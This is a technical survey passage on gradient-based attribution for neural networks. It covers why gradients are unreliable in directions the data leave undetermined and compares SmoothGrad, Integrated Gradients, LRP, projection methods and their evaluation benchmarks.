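The gradient still has a value in the undetermined directions, but that value depends on the model and is not a finding about the world. In a linear model, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its input. A corner pixel that is zero in every training image therefore keeps its random initial weight, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. The weight never affects a prediction for an image with a blank corner, but it appears in the gradient at full size. In a Gaussian kernel model, the slope for a feature is a sum of differences between the case and the training cases, so it is exactly zero if the feature never varies.

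The gradient is nearly as unreliable in directions where the data vary only slightly. Suppose a model's output is accurate to within 0.0001. The slope can then be off by about 0.0001 in a direction where the data spread over a distance of 1, and by 0.1 where they spread over only 0.001, even though the predictions look equally good in both cases.

Physicists ran into this problem when they tried to train models to predict the kinetic energy of electrons. Density functional theory computes the energy of a system from its electron density, the concentration of electrons at each point in space. *Finding Density Functionals with Machine Learning* (2011) describes a model that learned the kinetic energy from examples. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025) explains how early work of this kind produced the examples. The electrons were in a one-dimensional potential made of a few Gaussian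 dips, and a handful of parameters set the shape of the dips. The model received each density as a long list of values on a grid, so it had many inputs, but all the training densities came from varying a few parameters.

According to *Pure density functional for strong correlations and the thermodynamic limit* (2016), a model of this kind needs relatively little data to predict energies with high accuracy, but researchers realised at once that its derivative was "highly inaccurate". Such a model is useful because its derivative can be used to find the density of a new system. The search starts from a guess and follows the derivative downhill to the density with the lowest total energy. A noisy derivative leads the search to densities unlike any in the training set, where the model's energies are unreliable too.

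*Finding Density Functionals with Machine Learning* attributes the noise to the directions in which the training densities hardly varied. Its remedy was to keep only the part of the derivative along the few directions in which nearby training densities varied most. For the duplicated features, this means keeping only the part along the direction in which $a$ and $b$ rise together, so the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) of the three equivalent models all become (0.5, 0.5). In the physical problem, this removed the noise and the search for the best density worked, although the density it found still gave an error several times larger than the model's error on the exact density.

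Later methods used the same idea. Li, Snyder and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Machine-learned Density Functionals*, obtained accurate densities from a constrained search, and the 2016 paper describes increasingly sophisticated ways to keep the search on the manifold. These methods suit physicists who want a density similar to those in the training set, but they can't determine the true slopes in the discarded directions.

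Projection may not always be necessary. Saidaoui, Kais and colleagues (2020), in *Direct Scheme Calculation of the Kinetic Energy Functional Derivative Using Machine Learning*, report that they got a usable derivative directly from a model trained only on energies by choosing the regularisation carefully. They also found that beyond a certain level, more accuracy on the energies made the model generalise less well. *Can machines learn density functionals?* adds that a careful choice of architecture may reduce the noise in neural networks. Regularisation replaces the missing information with a preference for smooth functions, which works well when the true function is smooth.

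The physical case is useful because the correct derivative is known. Nobody knows the correct slopes for images, but the enlarged photographs of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues come close to a controlled experiment. At the largest size, each original pixel was copied into a block of 64 identical pixels, so the data determined only the sum of their 64 slopes. If the networks had divided that sum evenly, the total of the absolute slopes would have been the same at every image size. Instead it grew about eightfold, most likely because the copies had received different slopes that partly cancelled out. A heatmap of those slopes would show differences between pixels that were identical in every image the network had been given.

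They also found that, as training went on, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on new ones, and that this gap widened with the number of inputs. They suggest that away from the training images, a network's gradients tend to revert to what they were like before training. Explanations are nearly always for new cases, so checking a network's gradients only on its training data is misleading.

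In general, a network's gradient can change a great deal without any change in its predictions on realistic data.

### Inputs that mean little to a person

Even a correct and stable gradient is of little use if its entries don't correspond to anything the reader recognizes. The logistic regression for threes and sevens is an example. It has no layers to shatter the gradient, its slopes are the same everywhere, and it classified more than 98% of the digits correctly. But when Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the signs of its weights as an image, they found that a person could not readily see what the pattern had to do with threes and sevens.

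A pixel is only a position in the image, so if the camera moves slightly to the left, the pixel that showed the edge of a wheel now shows the road. Its slope then measures how sensitive the prediction is to a different part of the scene. Unlike the named substructures in the mutagenicity study, a pixel has no fixed meaning that a reader could look up.

Word vectors are worse in this respect because they don't form a picture. The network that sorted newsgroup posts received each word as 300 numbers, none of which stands for anything a reader could name. A slightly changed list of 300 numbers generally doesn't correspond to any word, so the partial derivative describes a change that no writer could make. Adding up the entries gives one score per word, which people can read. But replacing a word changes all 300 numbers by a large amount, so it is better to replace the word and run the model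 again, as with a categorical input.

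## Choosing between the plain gradient and its alternatives

Most alternatives to the plain gradient start from the same partial derivatives, then average them, multiply them or sum them in groups. They usually take little extra computation. The bigger drawback is that each measures something slightly different and needs an assumption that the plain gradient doesn't, so it makes sense to work out what is wrong with a gradient before replacing it.

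### Averaging out noise

In a deep network, the gradient can differ greatly between nearly identical inputs, for the reasons given in the previous section. SmoothGrad averages it over $n$ copies of the input, each with random noise $\varepsilon_k$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ added:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

This average has an exact meaning. Let $f_\sigma(x)$ be the model's average output over all noisy copies of $x$. The slope of an average is the average of the slopes, so

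$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[f(x + \varepsilon)] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)]$$

With enough copies, SmoothGrad is therefore the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. The kinks in a ReLU network don't matter, because a noisy copy almost never lands exactly on one. Jumps do matter. A decision tree has a slope of zero at practically every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad returns zero even though the smoothed tree has a slope. (LIME's local fit, which needs only predictions, can find that slope.)

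The equation also requires keeping the signs until after averaging. If the slope is 1 at half of the copies and −1 at the other half, the smoothed model is flat and SmoothGrad correctly gives 0. Averaging absolute values or squares instead gives 1, which measures how rough the model is around the input.

The noise width $\sigma$ can change which feature ranks first. For $f = \sin(3a) + 0.5b$, the noise multiplies the slope for $a$ by $e^{-4.5\sigma^2}$ and leaves the slope for $b$ alone. At $a = 0.4$ this gives:

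| Noise width $\sigma$ | Slope for $a$ | Slope for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 1.09 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Noise of width $\sigma$ multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$, so it removes fine detail and keeps broad trends. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe SmoothGrad and similar methods as low-pass filters for this reason. The ripple $0.01\sin(100a)$ from an earlier section can change a slope by as much as 1. A noise width of 0.03 reduces that to 0.011, while $\sin(3a)$ keeps 99.6% of its slope. The noise width is easy to choose here because the ripple is much finer than the wave. In an image classifier, nobody knows in advance which fine detail is noise, so it is better to compute SmoothGrad at several widths and see whether the main features stay the same.

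Smoothing takes one backward pass per copy, and people often use about 50 copies. That may be too few for the badly shattered gradients that most need smoothing. In the ten-layer zigzag network described earlier, whose slope alternates between 1,024 and −1,024, an average over 50 copies has a typical error of about 145. Reducing the error to 1 would take about a million copies.

### What smoothing hides, and smoother models

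Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference between the model's gradient and the gradient of its smoothed stand-in $\tilde f$ the explanation gap:

$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x) \rVert^2\, dx$$

Most explanation methods don't construct $\tilde f$ explicitly, so the researchers estimate the gap from how much a method changes the graininess of the heatmap. In the convolutional ReLU network from the previous section, SmoothGrad lowered the graininess from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. The gap was 0.005 in the network with rounded-off ReLUs, 0.017 in ResNet-50 and 0.001 in the vision transformer.

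This estimate is crude, since two heatmaps can be equally grainy yet disagree about every pixel. Integrated Gradients had a gap of only 0.007 in the first network, although it measures contributions rather than slopes. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, whether or not it is useful. But the worry behind the measure is sound, because two models that differ only by a fine ripple get nearly the same SmoothGrad explanation, even though one of them reacts sharply to tiny changes in the input. Anyone checking for such reactions needs the unsmoothed gradient.

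Training a smoother model avoids the gap, because the smooth gradient then belongs to the model that makes the predictions. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced each ReLU with

$$\text{SoftPlus}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. A smaller $\beta$ makes the corner rounder, and a very large one brings back the ReLU. The networks took longer to train and, as mentioned earlier, ended up less accurate. Training on worst-case inputs is another option, which can also cost accuracy.

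Both options are for people who haven't yet chosen a model. A bank that has to explain last month's refusal can't use the gradient of a smoother model trained this month.

### Contributions from gradients

If the gradient is near zero because the output has levelled off, more smoothing is the wrong remedy. The reader usually wants contributions, and the cheapest version is gradient times input:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

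Multiplying the gradient by the input takes one backward pass and is exact for a linear model without a constant term, but it doesn't correct for saturation. On the earlier curve $f = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, it still gives 0.034 instead of 0.993.

Integrated Gradients measures the slope all the way from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

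For the saturating curve and a baseline of zero, the integral of $5e^{-5t}$ is 0.993, which is the whole change in the output. For $f = 1 - e^{-5x} + 0.1y$ at $x = y = 1$, the scores are 0.993 for $x$ and 0.1 for $y$, so $x$ now ranks first. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, because integrating the slope along a path gives the total change between its ends.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over steps. With 50 steps on the saturating curve, measuring the slope at the end of each step gives 0.944, and measuring it in the middle gives 0.993. Comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$ shows whether the steps are fine enough and takes two more runs of the model.

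Integrated Gradients requires a baseline and a path from it to the case being explained. Its attributions can therefore depend on parts of the model that are irrelevant to that case. Suppose $f = a + b$, so that each feature contributes 1 at (1, 1). Now add a Gaussian bump to the model, with height 1 and standard deviation 0.1, centred near (0.57, 0.43). The bump has practically no effect at (1, 1) or at the baseline (0, 0), and the gradient at (1, 1) is still (1, 1). But the straight path from the baseline to (1, 1) runs along the side of the bump, so Integrated Gradients now attributes 1.76 to $a$ and 0.24 to $b$.

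*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) reports a systematic version of this experiment. Murphy and Shrestha moved a bump around a circle centred on the baseline and recorded the scores at a fixed point far from the bump. The scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the path, an effect they call a shadow. They also followed the path for 100 photographs and found that Integrated Gradients accumulated most of its scores early on, while the image was still far from the photograph being explained. Their remedy, Reveal-IG, averages the model's output over a cloud of inputs that gradually narrows around the input being explained. Reveal-IG weakened the shadows but didn't remove them, and it took about 1.1 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.165 seconds for Integrated Gradients with 50 steps.

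### Passing the output backward with LRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs no path. It starts with the output value and hands it back layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it supplied. If unit $i$ sends the amount $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

The small network from earlier sections, $f = 3h_1 - 2h_2$ with $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - 2x_2)$, shows how this works. At the input (2, 0.5), the hidden units are 2.5 and 1, and the output is 7.5 − 2 = 5.5, so $h_1$ receives 7.5 and $h_2$ receives −2. In $h_1$, $x_1$ contributes 2 of the 2.5, so it receives 6 of the 7.5, and $x_2$ receives the other 1.5. In $h_2$, $x_1$ contributes 2 and $x_2$ contributes −1, so they receive −4 and 2. The totals are 2 for $x_1$ and 3.5 for $x_2$, which add up to 5.5.

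Gradient times input gives the same numbers here, 2 × 1 and 0.5 × 7. Sarpong and Commey list this among the known equivalences, noting that the basic form of LRP reduces to gradient times input on ReLU networks without constant terms (biases). In such a network, basic LRP therefore has the same faults as gradient times input, including the jumps.

Other LRP rules give different answers. One widely used rule passes the value back only through positive amounts. In the example, $h_1$ then receives all 5.5, $x_1$ gets 4.4 and $x_2$ gets 1.1, so the ranking reverses. Even the treatment of biases can change the result. In the earlier two-symptom case, the score is $a + b$ up to a maximum of 1, which a ReLU network can compute as $\max(0, a + b) - \max(0, a + b - 1)$. At $a = b = 1$, the basic rule gives both symptoms zero if the bias of −1 keeps its own share. Arras and colleagues instead spread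 the bias evenly over the inputs, which gives each symptom 0.5.

LRP takes a single backward pass and works for units without a derivative, but someone has to choose a rule for every type of layer. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) say in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that no single rule suits all models and datasets. An LRP heatmap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules produced it, just as a contribution is hard to interpret without knowing its baseline.

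### Reducing the number of entries

With thousands of inputs, even a correct list of contributions is too long to read. Contributions are easy to group, because a group's contribution is the sum of its members' contributions and the total stays the same. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) grouped the inputs of a network that played the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The network received four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. They compared the average LRP score of the pixels in the ball, the paddle and the "tunnel" (a gap at the side of the wall) with the average over all pixels. Early in training, the scores concentrated on the ball. The paddle became more prominent as the network learned to aim, and the corners did later, once the network had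 learned to send the ball through a tunnel to the top of the wall.

Slopes need more care, because the slope of a group depends on how its members move. If each feature $i$ changes at the rate $v_i$, the output changes at the rate

$$\sum_i v_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For a patch of pixels that brightens evenly, this is the sum of the slopes. The sum also handles duplicated features, because the data determine the total of their slopes, though not the individual slopes. Another common way to pool a group is to take the length of the gradient, which is 3.6 for the slopes (3, −2) and 0.71 for (0.5, 0.5), although the two models make the same predictions. Length is a reasonable choice for word vectors, which have no natural direction of change, but it keeps the noise that the sum cancels.

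Projection, the remedy that worked for the density functionals in the previous section, does the same for directions that nobody has named. If the columns of $V$ are unit vectors along the directions in which nearby data vary most, the projected gradient is

$$g_{\text{proj}} = V V^{\top} \nabla f(x)$$

Projecting the gradient requires having enough data near the case and choosing how many directions to keep. It also removes any real response to unusual changes, such as a fault in one of two sensors that normally agree.

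Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, proposes a filter that takes its directions from the gradients instead of the data. With $g_k$ the gradient at training case $k$, it starts from the matrix

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k g_k^{\top}$$

drops the directions whose eigenvalue is below 1% of the largest, and calls the result $M_K$. The score of a feature is its distance from the training average times its entry in $M_K \nabla f(x)$. Once $M$ is in place, this costs about as much as gradient times input.

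The filter discards noise, but it also multiplies the remaining directions by their eigenvalues. Suppose the mean squared slope is 4 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, with no correlation between the slopes. A case with slopes (1, 1), equally far from the average in both features, gets scores in the ratio 4 to 1. The method therefore shifts each explanation towards what matters on average over the dataset, making the explanation less local. The filter also can't remove every slope that the data leave undetermined. In a linear model, all the gradients are equal, so a leftover random weight on a blank pixel stays the same size relative to the other weights.

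### What the ranking tests measure

In the best-known comparisons, researchers delete the highest-ranked features and measure how fast the prediction score falls. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, did this with regions of photographs from SUN397, ImageNet and MIT Places. They compared LRP with deconvolution, another backward-pass method, and with gradient heatmaps. To get one gradient value per pixel, they took either the length of the vector of its three colour slopes or the largest absolute value among them. LRP performed best. The 2016 paper on LRP repeats the ImageNet result, but it comes from the same experiment and so isn't independent confirmation. That paper also shows a photograph of a scooter in which the gradient highlighted parts of the empty street. According to the paper, those pixels are not evidence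 of a scooter, but putting motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score.

Arras and colleagues ran a similar test on their newsgroup posts, using a network with 80.19% accuracy and the 4,963 test posts of at least 100 words. In the posts the network classified correctly, deleting words in order of their squared gradients lowered accuracy much faster than deleting words at random, so words with large gradients did matter to the classification. Deleting words in order of their LRP scores lowered accuracy even faster.

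Several developers of LRP co-wrote all these papers, which is a reason for some caution. The larger problem is that deletion measures contributions. In the earlier example of $f = 2a + 5b$ at (10, 0), the gradient ranks $b$ highest, but deleting $b$ changes nothing because it is already zero, so the gradient does badly on the test even though it is exact. Arras and colleagues deleted a word by setting its vector to zero, so their test favours methods with a baseline of zero. They acknowledge that the two methods have different objectives. A test that changed every feature by the same small amount would favour the gradient just as strongly.

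Lapuschkin and colleagues have better evidence that LRP is useful. A classifier for photographs seemed good at recognising horses, but its LRP heatmaps highlighted a corner of the image where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the prediction, and pasting one onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The experiment tested a specific conclusion from the heatmap, which is a good way to check any explanation, but it didn't rank LRP against the gradient.

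Two other tests are meant to avoid the problems of deletion. The first, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the trained weights with random ones and computes the explanation again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. An edge detector, for example, would produce an attractive outline of the object with any weights. The test is fair to a gradient because gradients depend on the weights, as contributions do. But it can only rule methods out, since any set of numbers that changes with the weights would pass.

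The second test, by Hooker and colleagues in 2019, removes the highest-ranking features from both the training and test data and trains a new model. A larger loss of accuracy counts as a better ranking. Retraining addresses a weakness of deletion, which is that the model may fail only because it was not trained on inputs with missing features. But the new model can use substitutes for the removed features. If $a$ and $b$ are duplicates and the original model uses only $a$, removing $a$ does not reduce the new model's accuracy, so a correct explanation of the original model scores poorly. Katakam found possible evidence of this in census data on incomes, where removing the top 5% to 10% of features slightly *raised* accuracy for most methods.

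The test also needs one ranking for the whole dataset, so it is of little use for judging single explanations. Katakam's five methods scored almost the same, with an area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) between 0.394 and 0.401 on the income data and between 0.374 and 0.383 on a set of credit card defaults. Gradient times input was second best on one dataset and last on the other, by margins too small to matter.

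Murphy and Shrestha scored several methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50:

| Method | Ranking by size | Ranking by positive score | Positive score on the object | Agreement with signed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.021 | 0.004 | 49% | −0.004 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 | 57% | −0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 52% | 0.020 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 60% | 0.080 |

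The first two columns come from restoring pixels to a blurred picture, or blurring them out, in order of their scores. SmoothGrad is better than Integrated Gradients at finding influential pixels when signs are ignored, but worse when they count. The last column is the correlation between the summed scores of random sets of pixels and the change in the output after removing them. The gradient's correlation is zero, as expected, because its slopes aren't multiplied by the size of the change. But even the best method reaches only 0.08, so none of these heatmaps is a good predictor of the effect of removing a random set of pixels.

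### Tabular data in 2026

Tables with few features should be easier, and two benchmarks from 2026 help check this. Katakam generated three classification tasks, each with 20 features of which only five or six mattered, and trained a network with four hidden layers on each task. Each number below is the rank correlation between a method's scores and a reference, averaged over correctly classified test cases.

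| Task | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | AGOP-IxG | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Interaction | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.62–0.70 |

Katakam doesn't give the last column, which follows from ties in the reference. In the linear task, 15 features share a true score of zero. Because a network gives them slightly different scores, the correlation can't exceed 0.76 even if it ranks the other five perfectly. The ranges for the other tasks assume that the reference also uses the true score of a single class, which in those tasks depends on only two to four features. So 0.40 is better than it looks, although gradient times input is still well below the maximum.

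The reference in the two nonlinear tasks is gradient times input, computed from the true formula, so a network with the right slopes would have done as well as the ties allow. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from the slopes that the network learned, so it is not good evidence against the method. As explained earlier, labels also determine only the differences between class scores, so the gradient of one logit need not match the gradient of one true score.

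In the sparse task, gradient times input gave 46% of its credit to irrelevant features, compared with 24% for AGOP-IxG. But the network had reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random errors, so it had probably used the irrelevant features to memorise some of those errors. An explanation that leaves these features out may therefore describe the data better but the model less accurately. AGOP-IxG also needs an independent test, because Katakam both proposed it and designed the benchmark, which did not include the plain gradient.

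Murphy and Shrestha included the plain gradient in a test on three regression datasets. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs to predict bicycle rentals, Californian house prices and wine quality, and explained 1,000 test cases from each dataset. The entries are in the same order as the datasets.

| Method | Signed insertion | Effect of removing the top fifth | Max-sensitivity |
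|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.10, 0.02, −0.59 | 0.68, 1.06, 0.76 | 30, 81, 21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.13, −0.39, −0.66 | 0.64, 1.40, 0.79 | 13, 39, 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82, 2.23, 1.37 | 0.64, 1.01, 0.89 | 6, 14, 5 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.01, 2.35, 1.51 | 0.85, 1.02, 1.01 | 4, 9, 4 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.97, 2.18, 1.44 | 0.82, 1.07, 0.93 | 2, 7, 2 |

(KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling combinations of features. Higher is better in the first two columns and lower in the last.)

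Signed insertion starts from an average case and reveals the features in order of their scores. An explanation does well if its high-scoring features push the prediction up and its low-scoring ones push it down. The gradient does badly because revealing a feature with a positive slope lowers the prediction when the feature is below its average, which is also why cement had opposite signs in the two kinds of explanation. Even perfect slopes can therefore have the wrong signs for this test. Multiplying each slope by the feature's difference from its average would fix most of this, but the comparison didn't include that method. The clearly negative scores on the wine data probably have some further cause.

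The gap nearly disappears when features are ranked by the size of their scores, ignoring sign. On two of the three datasets, removing the features with the largest gradients changed the prediction about as much as removing those chosen by Integrated Gradients, and on the third it changed the prediction somewhat less. On house prices, removing the features chosen by SmoothGrad changed the prediction the most.

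The last column counts more against the plain gradient, because stability is a fair test of a slope. Murphy and Shrestha moved each case by 0.1 standardised units in each of 50 random directions and recorded the largest change in the explanation. SmoothGrad, with a noise width of 0.15 standard deviations, cut that change by more than half on every dataset. Comparisons with the other methods are less direct, since those measure contributions. The networks' slopes varied a lot over short distances even though the networks had few inputs and only two hidden layers. With few inputs, such variation is easy to discover.

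### Matching the method to the question

Running the model again is still better than any method in this section for finding the effect of a specific change to the inputs. Otherwise, the choice depends mainly on whether the reader wants slopes or contributions.

| Need or fault | Method | Cost per case | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of small changes, stable gradient | Plain gradient | One backward pass | The slope holds over a realistic step |
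| Gradient varies between similar cases | SmoothGrad, with signs | About 50 passes, sometimes far more | The result is similar at several noise widths |
| Noisy gradient, model not yet chosen | Smoother activation or robust training | New training | Loss of accuracy |
| Contributions, nearly linear model | Gradient times distance from a baseline | One pass | The scores add up to the change in output |
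| Contributions, saturated or strongly curved model | Integrated Gradients | 50 passes or more | The same sum, and a second baseline |
| Evidence in a picture or text | LRP, added up by region or word | One modified pass | Another rule, and editing the input |
| Duplicated or correlated features | One slope for the group | One pass | The features really do move together |
| Many directions without data | Projected gradient | One pass, plus nearby data | The number of directions kept |
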